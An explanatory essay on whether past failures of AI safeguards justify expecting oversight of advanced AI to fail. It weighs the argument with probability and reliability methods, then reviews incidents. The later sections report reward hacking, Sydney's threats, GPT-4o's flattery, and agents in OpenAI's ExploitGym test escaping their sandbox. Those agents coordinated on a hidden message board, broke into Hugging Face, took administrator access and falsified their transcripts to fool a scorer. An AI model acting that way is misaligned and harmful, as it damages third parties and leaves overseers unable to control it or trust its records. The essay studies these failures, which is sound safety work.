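# Do past failures of AI safeguards justify expecting future oversight to fail?

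## What the argument says and what it must show

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) use several kinds of safeguards. They train a system to decline dangerous requests, test it before release, screen its inputs and outputs, and keep people on hand who can shut it down. The people, rules and safeguards meant to detect and correct bad behaviour by the system are together called oversight. Individual safeguards have failed many times, often surprising the companies responsible. Some researchers infer that oversight of far more capable systems will fail too. Others see in the same history failures that engineers caught and repaired, and infer that oversight improves with practice.

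The inference from past failures to future ones matters because nobody can test oversight on systems that do not exist yet. Several companies hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most intellectual work, and some researchers expect that superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability, will follow. Experience with current systems is a good part of the available evidence about future systems.

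### How people supervise an AI system

Most of the systems at issue run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text and, increasingly, to operate other software. Developers shape a model's behaviour by training it on human feedback. People rate the model's answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kind of answer they rated well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, calls this method effective but warns that approval is an imperfect measure of good behaviour. A model trained too hard to win approval may flatter or deceive its users.

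In refusal training, developers collect examples of requests a model should decline, including disguised requests that got past an earlier version, and train the model to decline them. They usually add filters, which are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model returns. Refusal training tends to lag behind attackers because developers need an example of a failure before they can train against it.

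In behavioural testing, evaluators set the model tasks and record what it does. Sometimes they try to provoke harmful behaviour, which is called red-teaming. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a survey of research priorities in AI safety, notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Some recent models can also recognise a test and behave differently in it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

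In automated auditing, AI systems do much of this work. One system tries to elicit misbehaviour from another, and a third judges the result. Auditors can cover far more conversations this way than human testers could read, but they have to rely on the third system's judgement.

Monitoring continues after release and may cover users' requests, the system's actions, or its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer or act. Reading the chain of thought is a good way to spot faulty or misleading reasoning, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the text does not always reflect what drives the answer. If developers train a model to produce innocent-looking reasoning, it can learn to mislead whoever reads that reasoning.

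A sandbox is a computer or network that engineers have cut off from the outside world for testing. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, can write and run programs in a sandbox without affecting anyone else. The isolation limits harm as long as it holds, but it also limits the useful work the agent can do.

In human review, a person approves a decision beforehand or checks it afterwards. People are slower than software, and they tend to accept whatever the machine proposes, which is called automation bias.

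Each of these methods sometimes fails, so developers combine them in the hope that one will catch what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth.

### Preventing failures and catching them

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, sort such methods by when they act and what they are for. They use "control" for methods that work before or during operation to prevent failures, such as sandboxes, feedback training, and requiring a person to approve each step. Oversight works after the event or at the policy level to detect failures, remedy them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. They count red-teaming as oversight because finding a weakness doesn't prevent a failure until somebody applies a control.

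Manheim and Homewood use "supervision" to mean control and oversight together, and banking fraud is one of their examples. A bank stops some fraudulent payments on the spot and discovers others later, in time to reverse them. A car's fuel injection runs too fast for a person to supervise this way, so engineers build in the limits beforehand. Manheim and Homewood conclude that meaningful supervision is not always possible. A developer who reports that there is "a human in the loop" therefore still has to explain which risk the human addresses and why that person could spot a failure and act on it.

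In the wider debate, "oversight" usually covers both control, which means preventing forbidden actions, and oversight in the narrow sense of catching and correcting them. The argument from past failures uses the word in the wide sense, but the distinction still matters when interpreting those failures. Suppose an AI agent does something its developers had forbidden, and an engineer notices within the hour and shuts it down. Control has failed, but whether narrow oversight has also failed depends on what the agent did in that hour and whether anyone can undo it. We can't tell from a tally of incidents whether both failed unless it includes who noticed and how soon.

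### The argument, step by step

The argument from past failures has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Safeguards on AI systems have failed repeatedly, in ways their developers did not expect.
2. The next safeguards, and the conditions they will work under, resemble the past ones.
3. The people who build and run them will keep making mistakes.
4. The room for mistakes is shrinking.
5. So people should expect oversight of advanced AI systems to fail.

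Few people dispute that AI safeguards have failed in the past. It is less certain that future cases will resemble past ones, and unless they do, the past failures are weak evidence about future oversight. The record could overstate the danger if engineers have learned enough from earlier failures to make the next safeguards much better, or understate it if future systems are so much more capable that they are far harder to oversee than today's.

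People will almost certainly keep making mistakes, but that alone proves little. Airlines and hospitals also depend on fallible people, and their safety depends on whether the safeguards around those people contain an error before it does serious damage. The argument therefore depends heavily on the premise that the room for mistakes is shrinking. If overseers have less time to react, or fewer ways to reverse what a system has done, an error rate that used to be tolerable no longer is.

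Even with all four premises, the conclusion is unclear until someone defines "fail." Both supporters and critics of the argument switch between three different claims.

The mildest claim is that some safeguard will fail at some time. Beyond the record of past failures, it assumes little more than that developers will keep using imperfect safeguards on a large scale. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the guardrails of 19 AI systems in commercial use. It also reports that developers have greatly increased the effort needed to break their safeguards, so the claim is compatible with steady improvement, and an optimist can accept it without giving up anything important.

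A much stronger claim is that oversight as a whole will fail, meaning that bad behaviour gets past every layer or that people discover it too late to correct it. A long list of single failures does not establish this, because one layer could fail every month for years without all of them failing at once. The argument must show that the layers share weaknesses, or that the people behind them would not notice a failure or would not act on it. It must also give a time frame, since failure within five years is a very different forecast from failure within five centuries.

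The most serious claim is that the failure will be irreversible. Some past failures have caused deaths, which are irreversible, but this claim concerns a loss of control from which humanity never recovers. The historical record cannot contain an example, because people must survive to keep it, so the absence of one is only weak evidence of safety. Past recoverable failures, however numerous, also don't show that the next one will be unrecoverable. Supporting the claim requires an account of what advanced systems will be able to do and how quickly they could do it.

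A person can be alarmed about future oversight without expecting it to fail. Someone who puts the chance of an irreversible failure at one in twenty, for example, would have good reason to want a great deal of caution.

### Yampolskiy's strong version

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defends the boldest form of the argument. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists picked locks, escapes from high-security prisons, emptied bank vaults, forged signatures and broken codes. It claims that of all humanity's attempts to make things secure, "not a single example exists, which has not eventually failed". From this it derives what it calls the Fundamental Theorem of Security, which states that every security system will eventually fail.

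The paper supports this with a timeline of sixteen AI failures. It begins in 1959, with a "General Problem Solver" that could not solve real-world problems, and ends in 2016, with a fatal crash of a self-driving car and a chatbot that turned abusive on Twitter. The paper generalizes from these cases that an AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X. Yampolskiy also sees an exponential trend and predicts that failures will become more frequent and more serious as AI grows more capable. *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2019) repeats this prediction.

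The timeline is weaker evidence than the rule suggests. Ten of the sixteen entries date from 2015 or 2016, the two years before publication, and Yampolskiy thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for sending him examples. A list compiled this way will favour failures that were recently in the news. Most of the entries are products that did their job badly, and only a couple are safeguards, such as a filter that let unsuitable videos through to children.

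Two entries even count against the pessimistic reading. One is AlphaGo, the Go program that lost a game in 2016. It won the other four games of the match, and the same paper lists its victory among the triumphs of AI. The other is the Soviet early-warning system that reported an American nuclear attack in 1983. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false, and the Soviet Union launched no missiles, so the wider arrangement worked even though one safeguard failed.

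The word "eventually" leaves the time to failure open. If a safeguard has a constant chance *p* of failing in any year, its chance of failing at least once in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With *p* at one in a thousand, failure within ten thousand years is practically certain, while the chance of failure within thirty years is about 3 per cent. Both figures are consistent with the theorem. A lock that keeps burglars out for forty years before one gets in has "eventually failed", even though it gave its owner good service. The paper's advice to anyone whose security system has not failed is to "just wait longer", so no period of good service, however long, could count against the claim. A forecast about AI oversight needs a failure rate, which the theorem does not provide.

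The rule also has exceptions. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, concedes that engineers can verify a simple tic-tac-toe program line by line and that such a program is fully controllable and safe. The paper also quotes an early warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known pessimists about AI, against declaring safe AI impossible too soon, since a single counterexample refutes a claim about every possible approach. Past failures alone therefore don't establish that future oversight will fail. Yampolskiy needs a reason why capable systems in particular will defeat their safeguards, and he offers some. One is that testers of a flight-booking program can list the errors to check for, such as a departure after the date of arrival, but nobody can write such a list for a system that invents new physics.

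Yampolskiy's best answer to the objection about "eventually" is that people would get no second attempt at controlling a superintelligence. He and Spellchecker accept that most computer security failures are tolerable and that software engineers can find and fix most serious errors. But they argue that one failure with a superintelligent system could end everything, leaving no chance to learn from it. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine", one that must never fail however capable the AI becomes. He conceded that confinement makes a system safer and gives people more time, but denied that it makes the system safe.

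If safety has to last for ever, the claim that safeguards eventually fail is a serious threat, because any constant yearly risk adds up to near certainty. But the risk need not stay constant. If it began at 1 per cent and halved every year, the total over all future time would stay below 2 per cent. Past failures of safeguards don't show whether oversight can improve that fast while the AI systems also improve.

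The history may not be the right kind of evidence for Yampolskiy's own view. In the same interview, he explains that society has coped with people nobody could make safe because humans have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain an individual. A superintelligence would end that equality. The prison escapes and bank robberies on his list all happened while humans had roughly equal power, and society recovered from every one. They support the claim that safeguards fail, but he has to argue separately that a future system will be so powerful that nobody recovers.

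### Who stands where

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold the views closest to Yampolskiy's, arguing that humanity would not survive its first serious mistake with a superintelligence. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, takes the danger seriously but thinks their arguments don't justify their near-certainty. Jan Leike, who works at Anthropic on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, is optimistic that researchers can solve the problem. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect institutions and ordinary safety engineering to keep AI in check, much as they have with earlier technologies.

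Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, also argues from history but reaches the opposite conclusion from Yampolskiy. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a set of language models to extract the chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then compared the two men's arguments. LeCun's historical premise is that countermeasures have followed every technological breakthrough. Yampolskiy's, which he left unstated and the models supplied, is that no complex software has ever stayed free of bugs indefinitely. Both premises could be true. Koçak and colleagues found that the two men agree about the present state of the technology and both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but differ over how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from the failures. Because the comparison joins two separate interviews,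 it cannot show what either man would concede in a live exchange.

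## What a record of failures can prove, in numbers

Yampolskiy and LeCun both argue from history, but neither quantifies how much a given stretch of history should count. The oldest formula for doing so is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. If an event has happened on *s* out of *n* occasions and we know nothing else about it, the rule gives a probability of (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that it happens on the next occasion.

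The derivation for an unbroken run of failures starts by treating all values of *p*, the unknown chance of failure, as equally likely between 0 and 1. A given value of *p* would produce *n* failures in a row with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, so after such a run each value is weighted in proportion to *p*<sup>*n*</sup>, which favors high values. The weighted average of *p* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This is 2/3 after one failure and 3/4 after two, and it stays below 1 after any finite run.

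The rule assumes that the chance stays the same on every occasion, that one occasion does not affect another, and that the observer has no other relevant knowledge. Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of daily sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day, but he added that anyone who understands why the sun rises should be far more confident. AI systems fit the assumptions badly too, since developers repair the failures they find and each new model differs from the last. But the rule does show how much we can infer from a count alone, before adding any knowledge of how the systems work.

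### One record, several answers

Suppose a company has released ten generations of a model, and each broke the company's rules exactly once, in a way the company had not expected. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance that the eleventh generation also brings a surprise is 11/12, or about 92 per cent.

We can also count failures per run. The company ran each generation 10,000 times before replacing it, so the same ten failures occurred in 100,000 runs. The rule then gives a probability of 11/100,002, or about 0.01 per cent, that the next run will fail. Both this figure and the first one are arithmetically correct, so a pessimist can quote the first and an optimist the second.

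The two figures differ because they are divided by different counts of the occasions on which a failure could have occurred. The right count depends on the decision. An engineer deciding whether to let a single run go ahead unwatched needs the chance of failure per run, while a board deciding whether to release the eleventh generation needs the chance per generation. The board could calculate its figure from the small per-run chance, which over 10,000 runs gives a roughly two-in-three chance of at least one failure.

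Two in three is still well below 92 per cent. The per-run figure doesn't reflect how evenly the failures were spread. If ten failures landed at random among ten equal batches of runs, the chance of exactly one in every batch would be about 1 in 2,800. Such an even spread would suggest that each new generation brings its own fault, which would make the generation a better unit than the run for the board's question. Analysts could check this in a record with dates and run counts, but not in a bare list of incidents.

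The answer also depends on what counts as a failure. Suppose engineers noticed all ten surprises within the hour and undid the damage. The record is then ten out of ten for the claim that some safeguard will fail, but none out of ten for the claim that oversight as a whole will fail. For the second claim, the rule gives a probability of 1/12, or about 8 per cent, for the next generation. That 8 per cent comes from the initial assumption of ignorance, since oversight as a whole never failed in this example.

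The formula also doesn't determine which past cases to count, which is known as the reference-class problem. The company's eleventh model might be an agent that operates other software by itself. If two of the earlier ten models were agents, and both brought surprises, counting only agents gives 3/4. If the company has released 100 software products of all kinds, and 30 of them surprised it, counting everything gives 31/102, or about 30 per cent.

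The software-reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini (1993) address the same problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, where they ask how much confidence a good development method justifies in a new product. They separate two sources of error. The past cases may be too few to represent their class, and the new product may differ from them in some important way and so fall outside the class. More data helps only with the first. They ask whether building an automatic landing system is similar to building a system that carries the pilot's commands electronically, and answer that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. They accept statistical arguments from old products to new ones only when the two are very similar.

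Yampolskiy's reference class includes locks, prisons and bank vaults, and LeCun's includes every technological breakthrough. Both classes are far too loose, by Littlewood and Strigini's standard, to yield a probability that oversight of advanced AI will fail. A class limited to recent AI models is more relevant but much smaller, and it is also disputed whether even those models resemble future ones.

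### How far early failures should move an opinion

A count treats past failures as draws from a fixed lottery. Bayes's rule asks instead how well each of two rival hypotheses would have predicted the evidence. Here the hypotheses are that oversight of advanced AI will finally fail and that it will finally hold. The rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × (probability of the evidence if oversight will fail ÷ probability of the evidence if oversight will hold)

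Suppose that early safeguards had a 0.95 probability of failing if oversight will eventually fail, and 0.8 if it will eventually hold. The second number is high because engineers usually learn by trial and error. Early steam boilers burst and early aircraft crashed, and engineers made both much safer. Early failures therefore multiply the odds that oversight will fail by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. Someone who gave eventual failure a 50 per cent chance moves to about 54 per cent. Someone who began at 10 per cent moves to about 12, and someone who began at 90 moves to about 91, so these two still disagree by almost as much as before.

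These probabilities are invented, and a pessimist can reasonably dispute the 0.8. If successful oversight would probably have got through its early years without such failures, the figure might be 0.3, and the same evidence would raise an even chance of failure to 76 per cent. The conclusion therefore depends on how many early failures people should expect on the way to success. It is better to settle that before the failures happen, because almost anyone can say afterwards that they expected them.

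If ten failures each multiply the odds by 1.19, together they raise a probability of 50 per cent to about 85 per cent, but only if each failure adds new information. Ten failures that come from one weakness in one training method are closer to a single observation. And once people know that developers are still learning by trial and error, both hypotheses predict an eleventh failure, so it barely changes the odds.

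Other observations would better distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose the company's own monitors noticed nearly all of its failures before they did harm, and that this is twice as likely if oversight will hold as if it will fail. That would halve the odds that oversight will fail, lowering the probability from 54 per cent to 37. The probability would rise instead if outsiders had found most of the failures by accident, months later, if the same fault kept returning after the company had declared it fixed, or if the delay between failure and discovery grew with each more capable model.

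It would be especially useful for developers to publish predictions of how often a safeguard will fail, and in what ways. They show that they understand the safeguard if it fails about as often as they predicted, even if that rate is disappointing, but not if it fails ten times as often or in a way they didn't predict.

### Failures missing from the count

All these calculations assume an accurate record, but failures are more newsworthy than normal operation. A company may publish a long account of one bad run, but nobody reports the million tasks its model completed without doing anything forbidden. Readers see the failures but not the total number of tasks, so failures look more frequent than they are. Companies may also choose not to disclose embarrassing failures, which makes failures look less frequent than they are.

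Aviation documents its failures much better. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a legal and ethical framework in which the industry promptly reports all incidents and accidents and investigates them dispassionately. The US regulator then orders corrections and can ground a fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Software in general has no system this thorough. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reviewed the previous twenty years and called the failure to document results a missed opportunity. For example, it noted that nobody collected figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" of a program turned out to be false.

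The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. Every test needs a way to decide whether the system passed, which engineers call a test oracle. Computing is now cheap enough for testers to run far more tests than they could in 1990, and Littlewood and Strigini observe that doubts about the oracle then become more important than the number of tests. In automated auditing, the oracle is itself an AI system. If it misses half the failures, the true failure rate is twice the measured one. Even a million tests can't measure how common a certain kind of failure is if the oracle never recognises that kind.

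Uneven reporting usually makes failures look too common and poor detection makes them look too rare, but we have no reason to expect the two errors to cancel. Testers can estimate how many failures they miss by planting known ones and counting how many the monitors find, or by having two teams search separately. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team found a quarter of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about a quarter of the total, which would be 60. Together the teams have found 30, so about 30 remain. The true number is higher if some faults are hard for both teams to see.

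### When a repair improves the system

Under Laplace's rule, each failure raises the estimated probability of another. But engineers often treat a failure as an opportunity to improve the system, because once they find and remove the fault behind it, that fault can't cause another failure. They call this improvement reliability growth.

Littlewood and Strigini use a simple model in which a program starts with a finite number of faults, some of which cause failures often and others rarely. The frequent ones tend to show up first, so engineers remove them first. Each recorded failure is followed by a repair, and the time between failures gets longer. In test data from a command and control system, the expected running time to the next failure was 289 units after the fortieth failure and 1,054 after the hundred-and-thirtieth. The program became almost four times as reliable even as its record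 grew from 40 failures to 130.

The same data show diminishing returns from testing. Total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to failure rose less than fourfold. The remaining faults are the rare ones, which take longer to find, and removing them improves the program less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Testers would not wait that long, but if a company runs 100,000 copies of a program at once, as it might with a popular AI system, a fault of that kind will cause an error about every 18 days.

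Reliability growth depends on repairs working. Most models of it assume perfect repairs, or average out the bad ones. Littlewood and Strigini think this is too optimistic for safety-critical software, because a bad repair can introduce a new fault worse than the old one. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually stop improving because each further repair is as likely to do harm as good. But Bloomfield and Rushby report a statistical model by Peter Bishop in which, under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet of aircraft significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps flying in the meantime.

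A worse kind of repair removes the sign of a fault but not its cause. Training a model to write innocent-looking reasoning can do this. Suppose monitors detect one failure in five, so that ten detected failures in 100,000 runs mean about fifty real ones. After a repair, the monitors detect only two. The same record could mean that the real number has fallen to ten, or that it is still fifty and the monitors now detect only one in twenty-five.

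To tell whether a repair fixed a fault or only hid it, testers need evidence that the repair could not have influenced. They can use new cases that the repair team never saw, or a different method of detection, such as checking what the model did to the files instead of what it wrote about them. They can also look for the cause and confirm that it is gone. An incident report that says only that the behaviour stopped is weak evidence that the system has become more reliable.

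### What a clean record is worth

Optimists have to meet the same standard when they point to a long run without failures. By the rule of three, if a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n* and smaller when *p* is higher.

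A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3 per cent, and 100,000 with a rate of up to 0.003 per cent. At 0.003 per cent, a system that performs ten million tasks a day would fail 300 times a day. The bound assumes that the trials resemble real use and that the testers would have recognised a failure.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated the chance that a program with no failures so far will keep running without one. An observer who starts with no opinion, and has watched the program run without failure for a time *t*<sub>0</sub>, should put the chance of a further failure-free time *t* at *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10 per cent. For the chance of another billion failure-free hours to reach 50 per cent, the observer must already have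 seen a billion.

A common requirement in aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a billion hours is around 115,000 years, so testing would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running at once. Aircraft makers instead get most of their confidence from a detailed understanding of the design, and use testing to add to it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's illustration, if engineers are already 95 per cent confident that a system has no faults, a period without failure justifies expecting another ten times as long, rather than just one of the same length. Makers can then justify confidence in a year of safe flying before the first aircraft enters service, and each safe year supports confidence in the next.

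Bloomfield and Rushby think this route is currently unavailable for AI. Developers shape an AI system's behaviour experimentally, through training, and cannot explain its inner workings well enough to justify strong confidence beforehand. That leaves testing, which cannot demonstrate the required reliability. For AI that might threaten human existence, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a target of one failure in a trillion, a thousand times stricter than for airliners, though they call all such figures speculative. If this is a rate per hour, demonstrating it by testing alone would take more than 100 million years of operation without failure.

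This is a serious problem for anyone who claims to know that oversight will hold. It gives much less support to anyone who claims to know that it will fail, because a system can be extremely reliable before anyone can prove that it is. Littlewood and Strigini make this point themselves, and note that very reliable products containing complex software exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

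The limit on what anyone can prove depends on the system and on the evidence people can gather about it. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini complain that other writers had credited them with a fixed limit, often a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. When a system is required to be more reliable than anyone can prove, they see three honest options. People can deploy the system and admit that their confidence is limited, decide not to deploy it, or settle for a weaker requirement and openly defend that as a political judgement about acceptable risk. British nuclear guidelines, which their 1993 paper cites, avoid the problem. They never let anyone claim that safety-critical software has a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 each time it has to act, so plants need separate protection as well. Separate protection for AI would help in the same way, provided that it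 did not fail at the same time as the main safeguard.

### Warnings that came to nothing

The argument from past failures also has an optimistic version, which cites failed predictions of disaster. People have warned that new technologies, and earlier AI models, would lead to disaster, and the disasters did not come. Critics conclude that warnings about advanced AI are false alarms too.

Counting false alarms properly requires knowing what each warning predicted and by what date. Critics often mention GPT-2, a language model whose full release OpenAI delayed in 2019, but the company's stated worry was misuse such as disinformation, not the end of the world. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said in 2023 that machines smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call that a false alarm before 2043. Many other supposed false alarms were proposals for regulation,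 which make sense as a precaution even when disaster is unlikely. Someone who gives a disaster a 10 per cent chance is also not proved wrong when it doesn't happen, because they thought that outcome nine times as likely.

The choice of reference class is a problem here too. Victorian doctors worried that train travel would drive passengers mad, but no serious body of experts thought railways would wipe out humanity. And some warnings look false because people acted on them. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, and when little went wrong, many people decided there had never been a problem.

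Even if we ignore all this and grant that thirty major technologies arrived without destroying civilisation, by the rule of three that record is compatible with a risk of nearly 10 per cent for the next one. The crying-wolf argument does work against a forecaster who has repeatedly named dates for disaster that passed without one. We should trust that person's next date less.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who is himself worried about AI, argues that pessimists who learn from AI's bad behaviour should also learn from its good behaviour. He notes that people treated the misbehaviour of "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that making AI safe is hard, but did not treat the scarcity of similar incidents afterwards as evidence that it is easier than they had feared. He allows that someone may use such cases purely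 as illustrations, without treating any of them as evidence.

Bayes's rule supports him, though it does not require failures and their absence to change an estimate by the same amount. With the invented figures used earlier, early failures raised the probability that oversight will finally fail from 50 to 54 per cent. An absence of early failures would have lowered it from 50 to 20 per cent, because that absence had a probability of 0.05 if oversight will finally fail and 0.2 if it will hold. So a pessimist who raises an estimate a little after each failure must be prepared to lower it, perhaps by a lot, after a long and well-observed period without one.

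A pessimist might reply that good behaviour is weak evidence because companies release only the models that behave well in testing, so we would see well-behaved models whichever hypothesis was true. That is a fair objection to counting good test results, but it applies less to behaviour after release, when people make requests that the developers never tried. Carlsmith relies mainly on this second kind of evidence. He argues that current models' good behaviour has carried over to unfamiliar situations fairly well, though not perfectly, but he thinks it is too early to take much comfort from that.

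## The record of failure: what went wrong, who noticed and how soon

How much a failure tells us about future oversight depends on what the safeguard was meant to do, whether anyone had predicted the failure, who noticed it, how long that took, and what harm it did in the meantime. These details rarely reach the headlines.

### Early failures

Reward hacking is the oldest kind of failure in the record. A system hacks its reward when it scores well on the measure used in training without doing what its developers wanted. In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of finishing the race, the agent went round in circles hitting the same few targets, and scored about 20 per cent higher than human players. The researchers could see on the screen what it was doing, and nobody came to harm. Earlier that year, researchers had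 listed reward hacking among the problems they expected with more capable systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) used the boat as an early example of the behaviour behind a far more serious failure.

In February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a chatbot built into its Bing search engine. It was meant to be a polite search assistant, but within days some users were publishing conversations in which the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened them. It told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model, and that it hadn't fully expected people to use a search tool for this kind of conversation. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five turns.

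OpenAI's tests missed a subtler fault in an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update, which the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025, flattered people, praised their bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts. It had done well in automated tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's manner felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured flattery, and it relied on the good test and trial results. Users complained almost at once, and the company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Researchers had known for years that training on approval encourages flattery, so this kind of failure was predictable, though OpenAI did not expect it in that release.

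People noticed the Sydney and GPT-4o failures quickly because they happened in front of large audiences. The serious failures of 2026 mostly happened while companies were training and testing their models, when few outsiders could see them, and they took much longer to come to light.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from hacking because it wanted to know what the models could do without them. The main remaining safeguard was the sandbox, which was supposed to keep the agents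 off the internet and away from one another.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on 12 May, in an internal service that many sandboxes shared. More notes followed, and the service gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents were also reaching the internet, which was forbidden. Around that time a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and some of the internet access, but agents kept using the message board.

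On 27 June a security monitor raised an alert. The staff who investigated traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but the on-call team advised that the run did not have to stop. A week later the agents used the shared service so heavily that it went down. Responders then found that agents had obtained administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the weaknesses they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July. The response leaders still did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, and by the end of 8 July agents had built a new one and regained internet access.

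On 10 July an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the public internet. Over the next three days agents used them to get into Hugging Face's own systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took further credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. It detected and stopped the activity, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitors flagged unusual use of internal credentials. Agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network and, that same day, gained administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials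 among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled two of them after the break-in. From this exchange, which Willison (2026) describes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that the attackers were probably its own agents.

The detection time depends on the starting date. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. That was 23 days after the June alert, 55 days after agents reached the internet in May, and 69 days after the note of 12 May. OpenAI's monitors raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. By June, people at the company had seen enough to justify stopping the tests, but they let them continue. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI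 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) states more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI was able to stop the activity once it understood what was happening. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut down the storage areas behind the message board. By 23 July, staff had reported that every run of the responsible model and closely related models had been shut down. Six days later, the company found one more version still running and shut it down.

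Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used the July message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was spreading, more than 90 per cent soon joined it.

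Many of these agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The agents seldom gave up. Within hours they had a way to produce the right answer to any task by cheating, but they believed that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and reject any answer they got that way. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version checked only the answer, so the attack gained them no points.

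Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had tampered with their own transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran. The trials were small, and in the cases examined the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer, never about deceiving people. But investigators rely on the same records, so if models get better at falsifying them, anyone who counts incidents by reading transcripts will count too few.

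OpenAI knew that its models sometimes cheat on tests and had put considerable effort into finding and fixing such cheats, but it did not foresee hundreds of agents organising themselves to attack another company. In its technical report, it calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. OpenAI found earlier signs when it went back through the logs of a training run that had contributed to the model. Forbidden communication between agents and attempts to probe off-limits systems had both become more common as training went on.

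The account of the attack is fairly well supported, because Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand unedited transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover the company's response. OpenAI is the only source for the missed warnings of May and June, although a company has little reason to invent a story that makes it look careless.

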